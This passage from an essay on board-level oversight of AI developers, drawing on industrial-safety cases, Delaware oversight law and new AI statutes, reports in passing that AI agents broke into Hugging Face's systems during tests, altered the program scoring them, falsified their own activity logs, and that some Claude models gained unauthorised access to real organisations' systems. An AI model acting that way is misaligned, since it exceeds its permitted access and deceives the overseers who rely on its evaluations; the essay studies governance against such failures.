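However, the members of these councils work for the executives who want the release. Their managers set their pay, choose their next jobs and can reorganise the council. Executives can also bypass the council, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint review board with OpenAI. A director who knows little about AI but can insist on an answer may be more useful than an expert who is afraid to say no.

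Technical staff should examine the evidence and settle most cases, but they are poorly placed to make the final decision when the chief executive disagrees with them. Suppose five members of a council of technical staff think a safety case is adequate and three do not. The company could require the council to send both opinions to independent directors before launch, and let any of the three dissenters speak to the directors without a manager present. The directors could ask what evidence would settle the disagreement and hold the release until the company had it. They would not need to repeat the tests themselves.

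Such a rule might backfire if executives pressured the council to appear unanimous. Directors could partly guard against this by questioning a few evaluators about releases that nobody had disputed. Alphabet's committee already has the access to do this under its charter. Only the full board could stop a release, though, and Page and Brin could replace directors who voted to stop it.

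## What the law requires of directors

No US law requires a frontier AI developer to have a board safety committee. But directors have a general duty to oversee their company's main risks, and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to describe how they govern themselves.

The general duty comes mainly from court rulings in Delaware, the legal home of OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large companies. Lawyers call it the oversight duty, or the Caremark duty after the case that established it, and it covers both having a reporting system and responding to its warnings. (Microsoft is a Washington corporation and SpaceX a Texas one, so their home courts need not follow Delaware.)

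### From Caremark to Blue Bell

Caremark International was a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to settle charges over illegal payments to doctors. Its stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the illegal payments. In 1996 a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing but agreed to set up a compliance committee. Allen wrote that a board must try to make sure it hears about such problems, and that an "utter failure" to try could make directors liable.

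Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors can breach the duty by having no reporting system or by deliberately ignoring the one they have. The court treated either failure as disloyalty to the company. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so a successful claim could cost directors their own money. The directors in *Stone* won because, although their bank had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions, it had a compliance programme and the board received reports on it.

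For years the duty looked almost impossible to enforce. That changed somewhat with the case of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. According to Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, stockholders found in the company's records that managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the minutes of the 2014 board meetings did not mention listeria. The directors did hear in September 2014 that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

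A lower court had dismissed the claim because Blue Bell had safety manuals, audits and government inspections. The Supreme Court disagreed because these measures informed managers, and the board had done nothing to make sure the results reached it. Strine listed what was missing: a committee for food safety, a regular time to discuss it, and a rule requiring managers to report on it. For a company that made only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical". The ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue without deciding whether the allegations were true, and the defendants later settled for $60 million.

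### Boeing's missing committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 another Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let stockholders go ahead with a claim against Boeing's directors. Zurn stressed that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk, but mostly financial risk. The full board set aside no regular time to discuss safety, and managers raised it when they chose to.

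The claim also met the second test in *Stone*. The first crash was a clear warning, but according to the complaint, the directors treated it mainly as a publicity problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. They had more than four months before the second crash, ample time for even a part-time board to commission its own review.

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees doing safety certification work. It had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019.

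In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. Federal investigators blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its factory workers adequately. By then Boeing had most of what Zurn had found missing, but the board still had not made sure that the factory followed its own procedures. One accident does not show that the new committee was useless.

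The law firm Weil Gotshal advised directors to oversee safety and to document their oversight. The documentation was perhaps "even more important for litigation purposes", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021). This is sound legal advice, but a company could follow it with a committee that changes nothing and only meets four times a year to record that it discussed safety.

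### Why most claims fail

A claim for failed oversight belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. Stockholders can sue on the company's behalf only if they show that at least half of the directors could not make that decision impartially. The Blue Bell stockholders lost part of their case in the lower court because the judge counted seven such directors and they needed eight. Strine counted a retired finance chief as the eighth because he owed his career to the chief executive's family. He had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question, but suing someone is a much bigger step.

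The stockholders then have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just that they were careless or that their reporting system worked badly. Strine observed that plaintiffs usually lose when the company has a relevant committee, regular reports to the board or outside auditors. A court dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors over a defect that had killed customers, because the company had a system for reporting risks and the plaintiffs argued only that it should have been better. Another claim failed because managers had deliberately hidden the misconduct from the audit committee. A committee can therefore protect its members from liability even if it does little to prevent harm to other people.

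Hackers put malicious code into software made by SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, but neither reported to the full board on it for 26 months. In 2022 a Delaware judge called this poor oversight but dismissed the claim against the directors, because one committee had received a briefing and there was no sign that the directors had acted in bad faith. By that reasoning, even Pike River's safety committee, which had not met for 13 months, might have been enough to defeat a claim.

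The claim against Massey's directors was stronger because the company had a long record of breaking the law. In his 2011 ruling, Strine wrote that Delaware "does not charter law breakers", meaning that directors may not let a company pursue profit through illegal acts. But he refused to block Massey's sale to Alpha Natural Resources. The sale gave the buyer the right to sue the directors, so a Delaware court dismissed the stockholders' remaining claims in 2017. Criminal law had more effect on the chief executive, Don Blankenship. A federal jury convicted him in 2015 of conspiring to break mine safety rules, and he spent a year in prison.

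Delaware made these lawsuits harder in March 2025 by narrowing the company records that stockholders can inspect before they sue. Stockholders can still obtain the minutes of board and committee meetings and the papers directors received for their decisions. They usually cannot obtain e-mails unless the company lacks proper minutes or they show a compelling need. Boeing handed over more than 630,000 pages under the old rules.

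Stockholders can still bring a case like Blue Bell's, which relied on what the minutes left out. But it will be harder to prove that a director learned of a danger informally and ignored it. The new rule may also exclude papers that a committee received only for information. If a safety committee noted an incident report without voting, stockholders might never see the report.

### Central risks at an AI developer

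Blue Bell made ice cream and Boeing made aircraft, so their central risks were obvious. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position, because nearly everything they sell depends on their models. A court would probably treat a model's potential to help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control as a central risk for either company. The argument is weaker for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising.

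It is much less certain that the duty covers a danger to outsiders when the company has broken no law. Most successful claims have involved binding rules, such as food safety or aviation regulations. In the SolarWinds case, the judge noted that the stockholders had not identified any law the company had broken. Courts are reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks, and releasing a powerful model might count as one.

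Outsiders harmed by a company cannot sue its directors for breaching their oversight duty. Only stockholders can bring that claim, and any damages go to the company. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in, but only under other laws. Damages for an oversight breach are also based on the company's loss. If a model did $10 billion of damage to hospitals and the developer paid $50 million in fines and settlements, the directors' liability would be closer to $50 million.

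State law has started to fill part of this gap. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework also breaks California law. Directors with no way to find out whether managers follow the framework would now be neglecting a legal requirement, as Blue Bell's directors were. This may be the most important effect of these laws on boards, although no Delaware court is known to have ruled on the point.

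A claim over the Hugging Face incident would still probably fail. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee received regular reports, and evidence of regular reporting usually defeats these claims. The claim would be stronger if the minutes showed that directors knew about the server crash on 4 July and agreed to let testing resume without working monitors.

### What public benefit status adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose in the company's charter. This helps protect directors who hold back a profitable model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, since a stockholder will find it hard to argue that they should have put profit first.

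The balancing requirement does little to make directors hold a model back. A decision satisfies the law if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that some person of sound judgment would approve. A board that released a risky model could say it had weighed the danger against the model's medical uses, and a court would probably accept that.

The public cannot enforce the requirement either. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that would have been about 24,000 shares, so a pension fund or a group of worried employees could reach the threshold. At OpenAI, which is not yet listed, only the nonprofit, Microsoft and a few other large investors are likely to qualify. Each company must also report to stockholders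 on its public purpose at least every two years, but it need not publish the report.

OpenAI's agreements with the California and Delaware attorneys general go further, because they give public officials something to enforce. Anthropic has no known equivalent.

### New Zealand's personal duty

New Zealand took a different approach after Pike River. Since April 2016, its Health and Safety at Work Act has required every company officer, including directors and the chief executive, to exercise "due diligence" over safety. Officers must understand the hazards of the business, make sure it has processes for receiving and acting on information about them, and verify that people use those processes. John Dow, who chaired Pike River's board, had left such checks to management.

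A regulator can prosecute an officer under the Act without showing bad faith or any loss to the company. An officer who acts recklessly can be imprisoned for up to five years. The Act also forbids insurance against its fines, whereas insurers paid the settlement for Boeing's directors.

The best-known conviction is of Tony Gibson, former chief executive of Ports of Auckland. In August 2020 a falling container killed Pala'amo Kalati, a stevedore on a night shift. The port had rules to keep workers away from containers that cranes were lifting, but workers did not always follow them. In November 2024 a judge found that Gibson had not done enough to make sure the port knew how its staff really worked, and later fined him NZ$130,000. The standard is demanding, because Gibson was an involved chief executive who took safety seriously in many respects.

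Non-executive directors may be harder to convict. The volcano Whakaari (White Island) erupted in 2019 and killed 22 people. The safety regulator charged three brothers who were directors of the company that owned the island, but a judge dismissed the charges in 2023 because the evidence did not show what each brother had done or failed to do as a director. Gibson ran the port, so there was far more evidence of what he knew and decided. In 2025 the government proposed to make clear that directors should govern and leave daily safety management to managers. This is similar to the distinction Dow drew.

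A similar duty would have required an AI developer's directors to ask whether monitors were running during dangerous tests, and to check the answer. It might also discourage the specialists a safety committee most needs from joining. Someone like Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's committee while publicly calling the industry's risks too high, might hesitate if he could be prosecuted after a disaster.

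### The AI laws

The newest rules apply specifically to AI developers. Only the European Union's code of practice mentions a board committee.

| Rule | In force | What it requires of boards or internal governance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 | Under the code, oversight by a board committee or another independent body, with resources and internal assurance | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
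| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published account of "internal governance practices"; quarterly sharing of staff safety disclosures with directors | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published account of "internal governance practices" | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In stages from January 2027 | The same two requirements as California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

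In July 2025, the European Commission published a code to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, monitoring how managers do so, and providing assurance that the safeguards work. A developer can meet the oversight requirement by giving that role to a committee of the board "in its supervisory function", meaning the part of the board that oversees managers, or to another suitable independent body.

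The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. This is stricter than the mining industry's tailings standard, which lets the executive responsible for a dam's safety also run production. An internal audit function or equivalent must support the person in charge of assurance, and everyone with these responsibilities needs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

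The code would give most boards better information, but it does not require the committee to have a veto. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, whose charter does not mention AI, does not clearly meet the code's terms, so Google may need to point to another body that is independent enough. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not fined any developer under these rules.

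California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they review risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

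None of these provisions specifies who should make the decision, so a developer could comply by writing that the chief executive decides alone. The law may even discourage ambitious promises about boards, because a developer that promised board approval for every major release could face a penalty if it made one without that approval. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

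SB 53 helps directors more through its whistleblower protections. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. If the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring had used such a channel, the directors should have heard their warning within three months.

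No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Under the amendment, a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* largely follows California's wording on frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but has no whistleblower protections (Davis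 Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three states define such incidents narrowly. A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may not qualify, unless the damage is enormous or the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might therefore fall outside the reporting rules.

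Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer follows the law's safety requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce them.

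These rules would have prevented some of the problems with the certificate for Vale's dam at Brumadinho. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Vale chose and paid its certifier. The audit also checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

Illinois requires the developer to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and to send that version to the state. It does not require the auditor to meet the directors, or the developer to give them the full report. A board safety committee could fix this itself by choosing the auditor, reading the full report and questioning the auditor without managers present.

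## What the cases share, where they differ and what a committee needs

The table rates each board or committee on its information about the main danger, its authority to stop the dangerous work, and its independence from the people in charge of that work. For authority, "good" means the body could halt the work on its own, "partial" means only the full board could, and "poor" means a controlling stockholder could replace directors who tried to halt it. The ratings are judgements, and some rest on thin evidence.

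| Case | Information | Authority | Independence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP before Texas City | Poor | Partial | Good | 15 deaths |
| BP before Deepwater Horizon | Poor | Partial | Good | 11 deaths |
| Massey Energy | Poor | Partial | Poor | 29 deaths |
| Pike River Coal | Poor | Partial | Good | 29 deaths |
| Vale | Probably poor | Partial | Poor | About 270 deaths |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Poor | Good | Partial | Dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back |
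| OpenAI's committee, on releases | Partial | Good | Partial | Two formal delays, and others through requests for data |
| OpenAI's committee, on training and testing | Unclear | Unclear | Partial | No known intervention before the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic's Trust and board | Partial | Partial | Partial | No known intervention |
| Alphabet | Partial | Poor | Partial | No known intervention |
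| Microsoft | Unclear | Partial | Good | No known intervention |
| Meta | Unclear | Poor | Partial | No known intervention |
| SpaceXAI | Unclear | Poor | Poor | No known intervention |

Poor information was the most common failure. Seven of these rows describe cases that ended in an accident, a break-in or a defeat for the directors. Information was poor or probably poor in six of them and is unclear in the seventh. BP's directors read injury rates, Massey's managers falsified records, and Pike River's chair never asked for reports that already existed. Doubts about Vale's dam apparently never reached the board, and OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

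No safety committee at the four industrial companies had full authority. It is hard to blame the deaths on that, though, because the full boards could have stopped the work and none is known to have tried.

None of the cases had all three conditions in place, so they can't show whether the three together are enough. OpenAI's committee comes closest when it deals with releases, and it is the only body in the table known to have delayed anything. This is consistent with the three conditions mattering, but it is only one committee, and most of the evidence comes from its chair.

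Inquiries may also make information failures look more common than they are, because investigators search for lost warnings only after something has gone wrong.

The collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 suggests that the three conditions may not be enough. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, handled the bank. FINMA expressed concerns for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest ones. It said afterwards that its powers needed strengthening, so its authority may have been incomplete too. Rosenbacke and colleagues think overseers also need enough time to change the outcome, and something to lose if they fail to act. Pike River's directors had time, but New Zealand law then put no specific safety duty on them.

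A good design on paper does not guarantee effective oversight either. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 90 per cent for board-level oversight of risk. Seven months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests that the committee is not known to have reviewed.

### How many warnings reach the directors

Information is easily lost on its way to the directors, even when each layer of management passes on most of what it receives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning has to pass through four layers and each layer passes it on 70 per cent of the time. The chance that it reaches the directors is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, so they miss about three warnings in four.

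A separate channel that works half the time, such as an auditor who reports straight to the committee, would raise the share of warnings the directors hear to 62 per cent. Management's route fails 76 per cent of the time, and the auditor would miss half of those warnings, so both routes would fail 38 per cent of the time. Cutting the layers from four to two would raise the share delivered by management's route alone to 49 per cent, and adding the auditor would bring the total to nearly 75 per cent.

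The 62 per cent figure assumes that the two routes fail for unrelated reasons, but often they do not. Suppose monitoring is switched off during half of the dangerous tests, as it was during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody can then report anything about those tests by either route. The directors get only 12 per cent of the warnings they needed through management and 31 per cent through the two routes together, so the auditor adds 19 percentage points instead of 38. Much the same happens if the auditor relies on the team leader's summary, or if engineers are too frightened to talk to anyone.

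Many large companies already check risks in several layers. Commonly, operating staff manage the risks of their own work, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors report to the board on both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests how AI developers could adopt this arrangement and reports the main criticisms of it. The risk specialists may not realise that they see only what the operating staff choose to show them, and everyone may relax because someone else is supposed to be checking.

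In a survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent said their organisations followed this model, but Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it works. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. At multinational companies in Germany, managers whose units had been audited perceived a larger fall in risk than other managers did, but this measures their opinion, not the risk itself.

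A committee therefore gains most from a second source of information that draws on different evidence from the first. For example, an auditor who can read the test logs is more useful than one who interviews the people who wrote the summary.

### Where the comparison with industry breaks down

Overseeing AI should be easier than overseeing a refinery in one respect. The danger at Texas City built up through years of budgets, staffing choices and postponed repairs, and no single vote would have removed it. Releasing a model is a single decision with a set date, and customers can usually keep using the old model if the release is delayed by a week. The largest training runs are also few, expensive and planned in advance. A developer can stop a run with a command, whereas Vale's dam stayed dangerous for years after the company stopped adding waste.

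But much of the danger comes before a release. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have got out during tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

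AI also changes faster than mines or refineries. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the average gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a committee that meets quarterly gets about one meeting per release. A judgement can go out of date sooner. In August 2026, OpenAI took 25 days to go from saying that Astra might have reached the highest level of cyber capability to saying that it had.

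The pace may increase further. Christiano thinks that within six months of AI taking over AI research completely, algorithms could improve more than they have in almost a decade. A committee that meets quarterly would meet twice in those six months. His forecast of when this might begin ranges from several months to several years, and he calls it extremely uncertain.

Measures of danger are also much less mature for AI. Pike River's directors could have asked to hear about every methane reading above a set level, but nobody has a comparable number for an AI model. Schuett points out in his article on internal audit that many of the risks have no precedent, so developers have little data on how likely or severe they are. A laboratory test may also be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation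 or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

The measurements may be unreliable in a way that has no industrial equivalent, because an AI system can tamper with the tests and records used to assess it. People falsified the records at Massey, whereas during OpenAI's tests in July, the agents being tested altered the program that was scoring them and falsified their own activity logs.

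These differences make it harder for a committee to set a safe limit and leave managers to follow it. The committee can still ask whether reviews have kept pace with development. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team needed to complete a review with a scope fixed beforehand. They do not claim that any particular ratio of the two is safe. They are worried about "review debt", the unanswered questions about one model that a developer carries into the next. A director can notice that the review of the previous model is unfinished without knowing how dangerous the new one is.

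### If rivals go ahead

AI developers have an argument against caution that had no good equivalent in mining. If a developer holds back a dangerous model, a competitor may sell something similar a few months later. If Massey had stopped work at Upper Big Branch to spread more rock dust, its competitors would have sold more coal, but that would not have made the mine explode.

Suppose a committee delays a model for six months because it is too good at finding software flaws, and a competitor releases an equally capable one after two months. Attackers now have such a tool anyway. The cautious developer has lost sales and perhaps some of its best researchers. It also has less money for safety research and less influence over the industry's standards. If the competitor has weaker safeguards, the delay may even have made the world more dangerous. A director who cares only about the public could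 therefore vote for the release.

Many people in the industry find this convincing. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer". Countries face the same problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

However, the argument is strongest for the misuse of abilities that competitors also sell. It does not excuse a badly confined test, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not a competitor has one too. Much of what a safety committee would ask for, such as working monitors, addresses this second kind of danger and would not require the developer to give up a model.

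The length of the delay also matters. Waiting three days for a missing test result is unlikely to make a developer lose its place at the frontier. OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in 2026 and withheld a model. The pauses were expensive, but the company still released two major models that autumn.

Another weakness is that every developer can make the same argument about its competitors. If every board accepts it, all the developers move faster than any of them thinks wise. Rosenbacke and colleagues believe this is happening. The argument also suits managers who want to launch. Directors should ask which competitor is close, with which capability, how soon, and how anyone knows. Anthropic already requires approval from its board and its Trust when a decision to proceed relies on this kind of reasoning.

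The argument is hardest to answer when the pause must be long. If a committee concluded that no adequate safeguard would exist for a year, pausing alone might well ruin the developer without stopping anyone else. Christiano thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination.

OpenAI has called for developers to act collectively, backed by governments that change the incentives. It has also proposed a series of capability thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but that the company did not specify the threshold. A board committee cannot create rules like these, but it could help enforce them inside its own company. Competitors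 would also have more reason to trust the company's promises if directors had the power to hold managers to them.

### Evidence that managers have not edited

A committee should receive management's summary and the raw evaluation results, including those from tests that failed or were abandoned. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses panels that advise AI companies or rule on some of their decisions. Such panels usually have less legal power than a committee of directors but, like the committee, depend on the company for information. The paper warns that a company may withhold or misrepresent information, intentionally or not, or hide an important point in a long document.

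The main drawback of sharing detailed results is the security risk, because they can reveal how to misuse a model or get past its safeguards, and each extra reader makes a leak more likely. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving people different levels of access, using a secure room, or making permission expire. Part-time directors also cannot read thousands of transcripts and may misunderstand the ones they do read. A committee would need people to read the raw results on its behalf, since without that help it might end up less well informed than before.

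That is the case for giving the committee **its own staff and budget**. An internal audit team could do much of the work. Schuett explains that a company's chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping the head of audit inside the company and hiring outside specialists when necessary. They also distinguish between auditing a model and auditing how a company makes decisions about it. Findings about a model go out of date quickly, as people discover new ways round its safeguards. Decision-making changes more slowly and costs less to audit, so a small team might sensibly begin there, for example by checking whether incident reports reach the committee.

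The committee's budget should be hard for managers to cut in response to an unwelcome finding. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes about Facebook and Instagram posts, through a trust that it funds several years in advance. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues put that board's annual budget at $20 million. A few specialists for a safety committee would cost much less, and very little compared with a large training run.

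Finding auditors would be harder than paying them, because few people know both AI and auditing. Their work would also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months. Another problem is that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. For software that astronauts' lives depend on, NASA tries to prevent this by giving the checking team separate managers and a separate budget. An AI developer could do the same, and let only the committee hire and dismiss the team's head.

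The committee also needs **direct access to safety researchers and outside evaluators**, without a manager in the room. The letter from the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October shows why such access needs written protection. Korbak and colleagues say Balesni had discussed work on keeping models easy to monitor with executives and board members, and believed senior people supported it. They also say OpenAI was still developing its rules on contact with outsiders while Korbak was working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. This is only their account, but a researcher who reads it might hesitate to call a director. A rule that nobody can lose their job for speaking honestly to the committee would help.

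Outside evaluators also have trouble getting access. Altman said OpenAI would give them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. OpenAI has procedures for settling disputes with evaluators and publishing their work. If evaluators could also take a dispute to the committee, the directors would learn what the company was reluctant to show.

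Managers may reasonably object that private meetings undermine them and give too much influence to whoever complains most. Schuett and colleagues note that whistleblowers' reports can be too negative, just as managers' reports can be too positive. Directors would have to compare accounts before acting on any of them, and part-time members may not have the time.

### Approval before training and internal use

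Better information is of limited use if the committee can act on it only at release. It should have **a right of approval over the riskiest training runs and over internal use**. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sets out a strong version of this for a single US project whose board would get its powers from Congress. The proposal sensibly lets any worried employee trigger a short halt but leaves restarts to the board, which would first have to be shown a safety case by technical staff. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

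Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the power to stop work to a supervisor inside the developer but independent of it, paid from a fund to which all the developers contribute. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop only a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
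- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a confined environment.

A board committee could adopt the same list and add the first use of a new model by the developer's own staff. This would leave chips idle and perhaps delay a launch. Managers would also be tempted to keep a run just below the limit or split it into smaller runs.

A more serious objection is that directors who approve a training run become partly responsible for it. If the run goes wrong, they may be slower to criticise the managers, because they would also be criticising themselves. They could also be drawn into running the company, which they have neither the time nor the knowledge to do. These are good reasons to keep the list short. If it produced five or six decisions a year, the directors could study each one properly and leave everything else to the technical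 staff.

The committee should also have **delay as the default when evidence is missing**. Management and the committee agree in advance which tests and reviews a decision requires. If any of these is unfinished, the work waits unless the committee votes to let it proceed. Pike River did the opposite. When its managers said the mine's safety systems were not ready for an audit, the audit was postponed while mining continued.

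This rule also changes what happens when a committee fails to meet. Schuett and colleagues warn that demanding voting rules can leave a board unable to decide. A manager in a hurry benefits from that if work continues by default, but has a strong reason to call the directors and answer their questions if work is delayed until they decide.

A real drawback is that some harmless models would come out late, including models that could help people repair dangerous software. The main objection is that evidence about a new technology is never complete, so the committee could delay indefinitely. Fixing the requirements beforehand partly addresses this, much as medical researchers decide what will count as success before a trial begins. Managers might still press for requirements that every model can meet. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that such rules do not remove discretion, which moves to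 the people who define the requirements and judge whether a model has met them. The committee should therefore approve the requirements itself and give written reasons whenever it lets work go ahead with one unmet.

### Secure seats and published decisions

Directors find it harder to cast an unpopular vote if they might lose their seats afterward. Schuett and colleagues recommend **protected terms of office**. Removing a member would require a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and more than a simple majority. The company could never remove a member for the substance of a decision. OpenAI's agreement with California gives its committee members no such protection.

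Protecting members from dismissal would make it harder for a company to replace someone who is lazy or out of their depth. It would also weaken accountability, because a handful of people whom nobody can easily dismiss would have power over one of the world's most valuable companies, and they could misuse it or be wrong. Fixed terms limit the harm they can do. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve for three years and can be reappointed twice, but a member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides. A single, longer term would remove that incentive.

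A controlling stockholder such as Mark Zuckerberg could still remove a director from the board even if the director's committee seat were protected.

Members without secure seats can resign in protest, which attracts attention but leaves the company free to choose their successors. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons, resigned after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them. The company set up a new advisory council later that year.

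Finally, outsiders can judge a committee only if it **publishes its decisions**. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for an account of its committee's interventions and for the board's written decision defining the committee's authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more general record. Before acting, the developer would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who made the decision and whether anyone could still reverse it. The public would see a summary without the objectors' names. If the developer left something out, it would have to say why and for how long.

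They would also have developers count how many decisions were challenged, how many changed as a result, and how many were stopped. They consider the number that changed the most informative, because a good committee may settle most problems before it needs to stop anything. For OpenAI's committee, that number would include the cases where requests for data delayed models without a formal vote.

Publishing a notice that directors have delayed a model hurts the developer commercially, because competitors learn that the launch is late and perhaps that something is wrong with the model. A developer could reduce this harm by waiting a few months to publish or by publishing only yearly totals. The main objection is that directors who expect publication may speak less frankly, keep blander minutes and save their real arguments for private calls. Some of that would probably happen, but OpenAI's two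 formal delays became public only through a lawsuit, and even a yearly count would be better than that.
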